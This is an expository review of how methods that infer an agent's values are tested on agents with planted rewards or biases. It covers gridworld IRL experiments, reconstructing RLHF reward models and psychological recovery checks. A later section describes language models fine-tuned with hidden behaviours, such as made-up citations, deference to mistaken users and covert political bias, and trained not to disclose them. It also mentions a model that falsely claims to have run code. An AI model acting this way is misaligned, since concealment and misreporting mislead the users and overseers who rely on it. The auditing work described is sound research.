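Researchers have not settled on one measure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use three. In simulated mazes and a simulated kitchen, they train a new agent on the recovered reward and count its successes. In two harder tasks, manipulating a pen with a robot hand and pushing a T-shaped block into place, they check whether the recovered reward distinguishes good runs from bad ones. For all six tasks, they also report the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the recovered reward and the true one. Their method averages 0.77 on Pearson and 0.85 on Spearman, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for AIRL, a baseline. In the block task, another method, DIFO, has a higher Pearson correlation than theirs (0.83 to 0.72) but a slightly lower Spearman correlation (0.79 to 0.81).

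The new agents run in the original environment, so their success doesn't show that the reward would still work if the dynamics changed. The correlations are vulnerable to the shaping problem. The initial stage of Chen and colleagues' method leaves a number b(s) unknown for every state, and changing b adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. The method fixes b by preferring small rewards and setting the value of end states to zero. This convention is reasonable, but a high correlation then partly reflects how well it suits the benchmark. A method with a different convention could recover a reward that produces the same behaviour but has a much lower correlation.

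Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, test a recovered reward in a set of environments that share one planted reward but differ in their dynamics. They plan with the recovered reward in each environment and report the largest loss of planted reward in any of them. They also let the method choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. Some parts of the reward can't be determined from a single environment, however many runs the method sees, but two sufficiently different environments can be enough. In the three-state world, an observer who saw the agent press "go" at A before the wires were crossed and "stay" afterwards could rule out the table that gives a reward of 4.5 for "go". By choosing environments well, the method recovered equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations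 that other methods needed.

These guarantees assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Villin and colleagues show that if the assumed β is wrong, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the planner the method assumes.

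## Can planted values be recovered from agents that make systematic mistakes?

If assuming the wrong planner makes value inference less accurate, one remedy is to learn the planner from the agent's behaviour instead. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 on agents whose rewards and mistakes they had planted. Learning the planner helped less than they had hoped, and one of their methods failed in a way that nobody could have noticed without the planted rewards.

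### Twelve agents

The agents move around randomly generated boards of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares have a reward, positive or negative, and walls cover at most half the board. At each step the agent tries to move in one of four directions or stays put, and a move sometimes goes sideways.

One of the six planners is optimal. The naive and sophisticated agents discount hyperbolically, as Alice and Beth did. The myopic agent looks only a few steps ahead, so it may settle on a nearby reward without noticing a better one. The overconfident agent overrates the chance that a move will go as intended and takes shortcuts past penalty squares. The underconfident agent makes long detours around penalties it would probably never have hit. Each planner also has a noisy version, for twelve agents in all. The noisy versions apply the Boltzmann rule to the agent's own, possibly mistaken, estimates of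 value.

For each agent, Shah and colleagues collected 8,000 policies and used a method to infer the rewards behind them. They then gave the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measured how much planted reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The results are averages over ten runs.

### Two ways to learn a planner

The standard way to find the best policy on a small board is *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues used a neural network that imitates ten rounds of these updates. The network takes in a board with its rewards and outputs a policy, and its adjustable weights can represent distortions such as an exaggerated chance of slipping. Because a computer can calculate how a small change in the weights or the rewards would alter the policy, it can adjust either one until the policy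 matches the agent's. It learns a planner by adjusting the weights with the rewards fixed, and infers rewards by adjusting the rewards with the weights fixed.

The *known-rewards method* first learns the planner from 7,000 boards, for which it is given both the agent's policy and the planted rewards. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards on the remaining 1,000 boards.

The *optimal-start method* gets no planted rewards and instead assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent and makes an initial guess at the rewards on all 8,000 boards. The method then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour of the agent under study.

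Both methods rely on the agent planning the same way on every board. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either a simulated optimal agent or a simulated Boltzmann-rational one, then held it fixed while inferring rewards. They also tried an exact planner that assumes optimality in place of the network.

### What learning the planner gained

The last two columns of this table average the figures that Shah and colleagues give for individual agents.

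| Planner used to infer the rewards | All twelve agents | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network, known-rewards method | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network, optimal-start method | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

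Over all twelve agents, both learning methods did better than either fixed assumption. But on the agents without noise, five of which make systematic mistakes, learning the planner was almost no better than assuming that they make none. So most of what the optimal-start method learned about the planners was how noisy they were. It averaged 86.4 per cent, and a researcher who knew only whether each agent was noisy, and chose the matching assumption, would have averaged 85.7 per cent.

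The known-rewards method's lead over the optimal-start method comes from only two agents, the noisy naive one (98.5 per cent against 75.8) and the noisy sophisticated one (98.8 against 77.0). On the other ten, the optimal-start method is slightly ahead. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he had expected known rewards to help much more.

The exact planner did better than every version of the network on all six agents without noise, including the biased ones. It recovered 98.1 per cent of the attainable reward from the optimal agent and 97.5 per cent from the overconfident one, so the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than ignoring the bias did. The exact planner was unreliable on the noisy agents, recovering only 8.7 per cent each from the plain Boltzmann agent and the noisy overconfident one, and between 47.7 and 92.1 per cent from the others.

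The biases did so little damage partly because of how the experiment was scored. As Shah explained to Filan, the score depends mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. An overconfident agent takes a foolish route to that square, but an observer who believes the route was sensible still learns where the agent wanted to go. The myopic agent is the most likely to miss the best square, and of the six agents without noise, it was the one on which the exact planner scored lowest, at 87.5 per cent. Methods that ignore bias might have done much worse on a test where the route mattered more to the score.

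### Good predictions from the wrong values

Shah and colleagues also ran the optimal-start method without its optimal start, so an untrained network had to learn the planner and the rewards together. They then moved the walls, left the planted rewards in place, and checked how often each method predicted the agent's next action. These are the results for the optimal agent.

| Method | Actions predicted | Attainable reward recovered |
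|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint training with the optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Known-rewards method | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that best predicted the agent's actions learned almost nothing about what the agent valued. It also best predicted the actions of the other eleven agents, and recovered 2.6 per cent of the reward from each of them, with a margin of error of 3.7. The exact planner recovered nearly all the reward, but its predictions were little better than picking one of the five actions at random. Several actions are often equally good, which limits prediction accuracy, but this applied equally to every method.

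Suppose an agent walks towards a square worth +10 and avoids one worth −10. Nothing in an untrained network makes it favour high numbers over low ones. If its weights happen to make it favour low numbers, training can fit the agent's behaviour by assigning −10 to the first square and +10 to the second. The predictions will be right, even when the walls move, because the same planner is still using the same numbers. The error appears only when someone gives the inferred rewards to a planner that treats high numbers as good, which then plans a route straight to the square the agent was avoiding.

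Exact reversal is the simplest case, but it doesn't explain a score near zero. If the network had reversed every reward, a perfect planner would have sought out the worst squares and scored far below zero. Potential shaping can't explain the result either, because a perfect planner with a shaped reward function would still have collected everything. The score suggests that the rewards were arbitrary. Shah told Filan that the planner and the rewards together produce the right behaviour, but that the rewards mean nothing on their own.

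Training adjusts the planner and the rewards only to make their joint output match the behaviour, so it does not favour the planted division between the two. The optimal start favours that division because it gives the network a planner that already seeks high rewards, which training then changes only as far as the behaviour requires. A researcher with only behaviour to go on would probably have picked the method that predicted best on new boards, which was the one that recovered 2.6 per cent.

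### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

With enough known rewards, a method doesn't need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. They reran the experiment of Shah and colleagues 30 times, using 5,000 boards to train the network, 2,000 to choose its best version and 1,000 to test it. Their method came close to the maximum score on all twelve agents and equalled or beat the known-rewards method on each. They suspect that the known-rewards method lost accuracy because it first had to approximate the agent with a planner and then work backwards through the approximation.

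Schwarzer and colleagues also planted goals in a simulated robot arm that circles the goal's mirror image instead of reaching for the goal. They inferred rewards from this behaviour and trained a new arm on them. The new arm scored 0.93, on a scale where 1 means being at the goal and 0 means being no closer than at the start, while an arm trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Three standard imitation methods, including AIRL, scored below zero.

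Mirroring is the same kind of reversal that can mislead joint training, but it does no harm when labelled examples show the correct orientation. In these experiments, random errors did more damage than consistent ones because a consistent error can be undone once it is known.

Labelling is the most demanding part of the method. The score of 0.93 required 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. On a harder task, in which the arm must pick up and place an object, the method scored 0.78 with that much data and 0.02 with 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task. The method also requires the agents to err in the same way during training and in use.

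It is hard to see how we would get known rewards for people. Filan suggested paying them in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximizes expected utility. This is ingenious, but it assumes that people are rational about lotteries, when the purpose is to learn what systematic mistakes they make.

Another approach compares several demonstrators who differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) reports that simulated demonstrators' errors distorted the reward function that standard IRL inferred, while a method that estimated each demonstrator's expertise inferred one closer to the planted reward function.

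### Recovering the mistakes

A designer can also give the inference method the agent's rewards and hide the agent's mistakes. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, planted biases in simulated drivers that made them more or less likely to notice ice, traffic cones or parked cars. Before setting off, a driver decides which objects to keep in mind, weighing how useful each is for planning against the effort of attending to it. The driver then plans perfectly for a road containing only the objects it noticed.

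Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers, recorded 125 trips by each and estimated all three biases from the trips. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less accurately. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip, but only 10 for hitting a cone, so even a driver with a strong tendency to overlook parked cars usually attends to them. The bias therefore has little effect on behaviour, which makes it hard to infer. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, they recovered other attention biases from 215 agents, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

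They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain one of these biases as a preference. The driver tended to overlook ice and therefore drove over it. The IRL method was given the true rewards but could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the amount of noise and the discount rate. Its best fit was still poor. The planted driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. So bad predictions can sometimes reveal that the assumed planner is wrong. This was possible here because the method could alter only a few numbers, whereas the network that recovered 2.6 per cent of the reward could alter nearly everything.

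A method can also detect a mistake that the agent doesn't make. Psychologists have reported that people learn more from good news than from bad, and more from evidence that confirms their choices. They measure this by fitting a model with a separate learning rate for each kind of evidence. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports that the same model shows both biases when it is fitted to a simulated agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has neither. A Bayesian agent adjusts its beliefs less as evidence accumulates, and this can look like bias when the model's learning rates are constant. The biases found in people may still be real, but this method would have found them even if they weren't.

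In other cases, the mistake leaves no trace in behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail. If one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time but the user overlooks half of all successes, the user will treat it exactly as an unbiased user would treat an option that succeeds 40 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true success rates can only guess which of the two users is choosing.

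Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who can interfere may do better if the bias depends on what the user already believes. For example, someone with confirmation bias tends to dismiss failures of an option they trust. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a user who overlooks successes at a fixed rate, because a run of failures contains no successes to overlook.

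### Agents that are still learning

People also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices approaches zero over time, the observer can learn that the viewer likes thrillers best but can't reliably learn how much less they like other films. The viewer may stop watching comedies whether they find them slightly worse than thrillers or terrible.

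The observer can learn more if the viewer gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Such a viewer keeps making mistakes but picks a slightly worse film more often than a terrible one, so how often it picks each film reveals how much their rewards differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's estimates of the rewards then improve steadily, apart from a constant that behaviour can't reveal. The same effect may explain why the known-rewards method recovered more from noisy agents than from the others, since a noisy agent's choices show how strongly it prefers an action as well as which one it prefers.

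### Better predictions of people

Several recent methods infer goals and planning limits together from human behaviour, where there is no planted reward to check against. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both what people are trying to achieve and how much computation they put into a decision. Their models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on routes, descriptions and chess moves, and the inferred computation was related to the chess players' skill.

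Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, add a planner to AIRL that looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They fitted the combined model to the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in the crossing task, compared with 54.9 per cent for standard AIRL, and 71.8 per cent in the overtaking task, compared with 62.9 per cent.

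These gains are weak evidence that the inferred values improved. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second, almost as high as between repeated runs of the same method. The better predictions therefore seem to come mainly from the planner. Plain imitation, which infers no rewards, predicted better than either method, with 68.9 and 79.4 per cent in the two tasks.

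Kim and colleagues ran one check with a known answer. They generated artificial behaviour from their fitted models and tried to recover how much each simulated participant's planning depth changed near a vehicle. The recovered ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the true one. They kept the policies for each planning depth fixed, so the check tested the inferred foresight but not the inferred rewards.

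## Can language models serve as agents with planted values?

The designer of Alice could write 18 for the cafe and 10 for the donut shop, and the program used those numbers at every step. A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, which training sets so that the network continues text in a certain way. No line of code holds its values. To give the model a preference, a designer has to train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*, and then check whether the model acquired the preference. The designer's record of what they tried to plant is therefore only part of the ground truth. The rest has to be inferred from the model's behaviour, which is the same kind of evidence that the method under test relies on.

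Designers can reward the model for certain responses, give it examples of a behaviour to copy, or train it on texts that describe the behaviour.

### Planting a reward model

Companies commonly adjust language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Let x be a prompt, τ a response, π₀ the language model before this training and R the reward model's score. Ideally, training ends at

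π(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule with the original model's habits built in, except that a larger β now weakens the effect of the reward. Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

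An observer who has both models can recover the planted difference in reward. The logarithm of π/π₀ is 0.38 for the better response and −0.62 for the other, and subtracting the second from the first gives the planted difference of 1. To turn this into a test, a researcher trains a language model with a known reward model and hides that reward model from the inference method. The planted value is then the reward model, including its faults, rather than the human preferences behind it.

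In *Insights from the Inverse*, an early attempt, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) rewarded two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, for avoiding toxic text. For each model, they then fitted a reward function that had to score non-toxic responses from the trained model above toxic ones from the original. On a balanced set of sentences, the recovered functions classified 84 per cent correctly for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, both slightly better than the planted reward model. An exact copy would have repeated the planted model's mistakes, so these figures measure how well the functions detect toxicity rather than how closely they match the planted reward. The researchers had also sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting, which supplied much of the information the method was meant to recover.

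The earlier ambiguity also appeared here. Eight reward functions recovered from the smaller model performed about equally well, although some heavily penalized toxic text and others heavily rewarded harmless text.

The planting worked unevenly. On one set of prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic text fell from 12.4 to 6.7 per cent, but the larger model's fell only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, which left little planted behaviour to recover. When the original training had gone badly, the function recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance. From that result alone, no one could have known whether the planting or the inference had failed.

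Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a model before and after training, but they do not sort the responses. For each prompt they take one response from the trained model and four from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's. If the network gives response i the score R̂(τᵢ), the probability that it picks i is

exp(R̂(τᵢ)) / Σ exp(R̂(τⱼ))

where the sum runs over all five responses. By Bayes' theorem, this is the correct probability if R̂ is the planted reward divided by β. The original model's probabilities and Z(x) appear in the calculation for every candidate and cancel, so the method never has to add up Z(x) over all possible responses.

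Beigi and colleagues prove that the comparison determines the reward function except for an amount that can vary from prompt to prompt. The method can therefore learn that one answer to a medical question is better than another, but not whether a good medical answer is worth more than a good joke.

They trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, against five published reward models and tried to reconstruct each reward model. They also trained new models on the reconstructions. The last column shows how GPT-4 judged the responses of these new models against those of the models trained on the planted reward, where 50 per cent means no preference.

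| Planted reward model | Spearman correlation | Pairs of responses ranked correctly | New model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest correlation, but in the detailed results it is the highest. The reconstructions rank about one pair in seven in the wrong order. If the correlations pool responses to different prompts, the undetermined amount for each prompt can also alter the correlations without changing behaviour, as shaping does in a gridworld.

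The new models behaved much like the ones they were meant to match. In one comparison, the original model scored 2.15 on the planted reward, a model trained on that reward scored 4.55, and a model trained on the reconstruction scored 4.41. But another method scored 4.52 with no separate reward function, by training the original model to favour the responses of the model trained on the planted reward. So here too, similar behaviour is weak evidence that the reconstructed reward function is correct.

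The formula also assumes that training reached its ideal end point. Real training only approximates it, so the model may have learned something slightly different from what the reward model scores. When a reconstruction disagrees with the planted reward model, the correlations alone can't show whether the method made a mistake or correctly described the trained model.

### Checking that the behaviour took hold

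A designer can use examples and descriptions to plant behaviours for which nobody has a reward model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Some resemble values, such as caring strongly about animal welfare or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are habits, such as making up citations. The ground truth for each behaviour is a sentence, so a researcher can judge whether an answer captures it but can't calculate a distance between the two, as they could with two reward functions.

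Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models. Half learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model with an invented name had shown the behaviour. The researchers then gave these models that name. They also used one of two methods to train every model not to disclose its behaviour.

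To check that the planting had worked, another language model scored each model's responses to 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, which is a low standard. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven smaller models from the same collection. Each met criteria, set in advance, for how clearly it showed its behaviour compared with the model it was made from.

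A model can also show the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted medical biases, including a bias toward choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They asked about each case with the patient's ethnicity included and again without it. A model that chooses the low dose both times has learned to give low doses to everyone. A method that reported a racial bias in that model would match the designer's record but be wrong about the model.

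Neither check establishes what else the model values. In a gridworld, the planted reward function is the only one the agent has. Llama, however, already had habits before anyone planted anything, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them. An investigator who correctly reports one of those habits gets no credit.

### Searching for the planted behaviour

The investigator in their experiments is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target model for a while and then makes ten predictions about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if a separate language model judges at least one of the ten to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best of twelve additional tools.

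Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Ordinary conversation revealed the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but revealed the tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Behaviours that appear only in particular contexts can be harder still to find, because the investigator has to think of the context. One group of models expresses scepticism about regulating AI only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In 16 runs on one of these models, ordinary conversation revealed this scepticism once.

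The way a behaviour was planted mattered at least as much. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents. The overall success rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of about 31 per cent for the models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest set, which combined demonstrations with the more effective training against disclosure, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

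In the best tool, a second model writes the openings of many texts, and the target model continues them. This suits a model trained on documents that state the behaviour, because it may reproduce something like them. Another tool has the target write the user's side of a conversation. When this tool was used on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, the model began to write users who said they worked there. The investigator followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Much of both tools' success came from recovering what was in the training data. An investigator can't expect to find a similar record of a value that no one set out to write down.

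### Are planted values easier to find than acquired ones?

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a single subject changes its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, even on text where the subject doesn't come up. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the differences in activations over the first five words or word fragments of each text, and translated the result into words. For a model that had learned to love cats by training only on lists of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

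An investigating agent received this information and could ask each of 33 fine-tuned models five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the activations did so for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues think the marks come from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by shifting its activations toward baking on every input. When they removed the shift from three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the marks but sometimes weakened the planted content. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

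This suggests that values planted in the usual way are easier to find than values that a model acquires in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 models and three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method, the quirk and the type of model still strongly affected how easily four tools could read the quirk from a model's activations. The quirk was often harder to read when they worked it into the data for a model's ordinary preference training than when they added it afterwards. It was generally much harder to read in a new model that had learned it by imitating another model's responses.

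Planting can also make a value harder to find, because it can damage the model. Wang and colleagues found that, across 19 models from the same project, one tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Their own medical models gave mixed results. Those with a racial bias revealed more of it if they stayed accurate on other medical questions, while those with a gender bias revealed less of it if they stayed good at conversation. Researchers therefore can't predict the success rate on acquired values by subtracting a fixed amount from the rate on planted ones.

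Kane and colleagues tested one method on both planted and unplanted behaviours. They fine-tuned a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small, random share of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished the seven models with planted behaviours from the original model. It also worked on an unplanted behaviour in Qwen3.6, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Updating 5 per cent of the weights that the method can adjust brought out 64 per cent as much of this behaviour as updating all of them, compared with zero per cent for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

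That is encouraging, but the method can only test for behaviours that someone already suspects. The ground truth is also weaker for behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues treat the outbursts and the drug recommendations as absent because an earlier large search found no prompt that produced them, but such a search can miss prompts that do.

### Keeping the value outside the model

Some researchers instruct language models to play particular individuals or users who are still learning what they want. They too have to check that the model follows the preferences it was given. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) avoid this problem in *From Weights to Words* by using language models to describe the options and ordinary arithmetic to choose between them. They were testing a method that infers people's preferences about films and moral dilemmas. A language model first proposes ten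 qualities on which the options differ, such as emotional depth or the amount of action in a film, and the method then scores every option on each quality.

A synthetic participant is a list w of ten numbers that records how much it cares about each quality. Two or three of the numbers lie between 1.5 and 3, or between −3 and −1.5, and the rest are zero. The participant chooses option a over option b with probability

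σ(βw · (φ(a) − φ(b)))

where φ(a) lists the scores of option a, β is 2, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For two options this is the Boltzmann rule. If a participant cares only about emotional depth, with a weight of 2, and one film scores 0.3 higher on it than another, the participant picks that film about 77 per cent of the time. The planted value is exactly w, and nobody needs to check whether it took hold.

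Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated 50 participants in each condition, each making 20 choices. The method correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of held-out choices between films when it used the ten qualities, and 55.1 per cent when it used ten random combinations of the options' features. For moral dilemmas, the figures were 58.7 and 52.2 per cent. These improvements of 9.6 and 6.5 percentage points were similar in size to those in experiments with people, which were 6.8 points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

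In another condition, participants could also correct the method's guesses about how much they cared about each quality. For dilemmas, this option added 5.7 points in the simulation but only 2.3 with people. The method's settings differed between the two results, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that the synthetic participants report their weights correctly apart from occasional random slips, whereas people may consistently overstate some concerns and understate others.

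Wojtowicz and colleagues knew every w, but they report how well the method predicted choices, not how close its estimates came to the planted numbers. The simulation shows how accuracy grows with the number of choices, but it doesn't test the method's assumption about how participants choose, because the simulated participants follow the assumed rule.

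## Does success on synthetic agents carry over to people?

Many designers, like Wojtowicz and colleagues, test a method on agents that follow exactly the rule the method assumes. Success shows that the calculation works for such agents, but it is no evidence that people follow the same rule.

### The inverse crime

Physicists and engineers face the same difficulty when they infer something hidden from its effects, such as an object's shape from the waves it scatters, and they also test their methods on synthetic data. In a textbook on scattering, Colton and Kress called it an *inverse crime* to use the same model to generate the data and to interpret them. They warned that this makes the task trivial, and advised that the program that generates the data should have no connection to the one that interprets them.

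Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, shows what a mismatch does in a problem with a single unknown number φ. Suppose the measurement is really a₁φ + a₂φ², but the researcher assumes it is a₁ε and solves for ε. The result is

ε = φ + (a₂/a₁)φ²

If φ is 0.5 and a₂/a₁ is 0.4, the researcher gets 0.6, which is 20 per cent too high. The researcher can't detect the error from the calculation, because the assumed formula has only one solution and fits the measurement perfectly. A method that assumed rational planning went wrong in much the same way on Alice's walk to the donut shop. A researcher who tested the assumed formula only on data generated from it would recover φ every time and never discover the problem.

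*Asteroid models from generalised projections (2020)*, on inferring asteroid shapes, warns that the inverse crime produces overconfident solutions and exaggerates how much detail a method can resolve. It advises varying the noise and the way the surface scatters light, as well as the computational grid. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging with electrical measurements, recommends an independent model for the simulated data, or at least a much finer grid. The practice continues in *AdjointFlow (2026)*, where a method trained on waves simulated with one numerical scheme is applied to waves simulated with less accurate schemes.

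Physicists can reasonably change the grid or numerical scheme and leave the underlying equations alone, because they trust the equations. No equations for human choice deserve as much trust. A designer who enlarges the gridworld or moves the rewards, but keeps the planner that the method assumes, has varied the parts that matter least.

Wirgin nevertheless defends the inverse crime. In one of his examples, a wave reflects off a flat mirror and the researcher has to work out where the mirror is. Even with the correct model and perfect data, every position φ + nπ/k fits as well as the true position φ, where n is any whole number and k depends on the wave's frequency. A second measurement at another frequency rules out the false positions. Villin and colleagues similarly use a second environment to narrow down a reward function. So a test in which the agent matches the method's assumptions can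 be useful, because a method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed under worse ones. A method that passes is ready to be tested on an agent that doesn't match them.

### Recovery checks in psychology

Psychologists who fit models to people's choices also test them on simulated data. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call the basic test *parameter recovery*. Their simulated player chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, which pay out 20 and 80 per cent of the time. After each choice, the player revises its estimate of that machine's value:

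new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

The simulated player then chooses again by the Boltzmann rule. The researcher picks a learning rate and a β, simulates the player, fits the same model to its choices and compares the fitted parameters with the original ones. Over 1,000 repetitions, Wilson and Collins recovered both parameters fairly well, though β was recovered less reliably when it was below 1 or above 10. They therefore advise researchers to simulate players whose parameters match those of real participants.

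Wilson and Collins call even a successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the process behind a person's choices is probably much more complex than any model of it. In another simulation, they showed the effect of a single omission by giving the player a bias towards the left-hand machine and fitting a model without one. The estimates of the learning rate and β were less accurate as a result, and improved greatly once the model included the bias.

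In *model recovery*, the researcher simulates players from several models, fits every model to every player and counts how often the model that generated a player fits best. Wilson and Collins tried this with five models. In the simplest, players press buttons at random. In the most complex, they learn from payouts and also tend to repeat choices. When choices were noisy, the most complex model fitted its own data best only 30 per cent of the time. The random model always fitted its own data best, but it often fitted players generated by other models best too. If all five models are equally likely beforehand and the random one fits best, the chance that the player was choosing at random is only 54 per cent.

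*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* reports both checks for two models of how people generalize from bad experiences. Each model generated 120 synthetic data sets, and the model that had generated the data fitted best in 104 of them for one model and 101 for the other. The correlation between true and recovered parameters was 0.75 for the only parameter of one model and about 0.9 or higher for the parameters of the other. These results show that the experiment could distinguish the two models, but the participants may have followed neither.

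Wilson and Collins make the same point about model comparison in general, which can only find the best of the models being compared. They want researchers to also simulate the winning model and check that it behaves as the participants did. In a case they cite, a model that merely repeats earlier choices fitted a simulated learner better than one that responds to wins and losses. But the learner switched when the good option turned bad, which the repeating model could not do because it ignores payouts. This check catches models that get the behaviour wrong, so it would not have caught the network that predicted behaviour best while recovering 2.6 per cent of the planted reward.

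### From synthetic drivers to real ones

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) tests a method on synthetic agents and then applies it to real traffic. When one car merges in front of another, each driver has to guess what the other will do. In the paper's model, a level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object, a level-1 driver expects the other to be at level 0, a level-2 driver expects level 1, and so on. The method infers each driver's level and the weights the driver gives to progress, comfort and safety. One of the two rival methods puts every driver at level 1, and the other fixes in advance who leads and who follows.

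The synthetic drivers reasoned at various levels, as the method assumes, and the recovered weights correlated closely with the planted ones. Tian and colleagues write that the comparison with rival methods on these drivers "mainly serves as a sanity check", because they expected their own method to perform best.

They then used 30 recorded merges to infer real drivers' weights and another 15 to test them. With no planted weights to compare against, they used the inferred ones to regenerate the 15 merges. The average distance between regenerated and real paths was 10.86, compared with 17.38 and 24.02 for the rivals. The regenerated drivers made the same decision as the real ones about whether to yield in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 and 60 per cent for the rivals.

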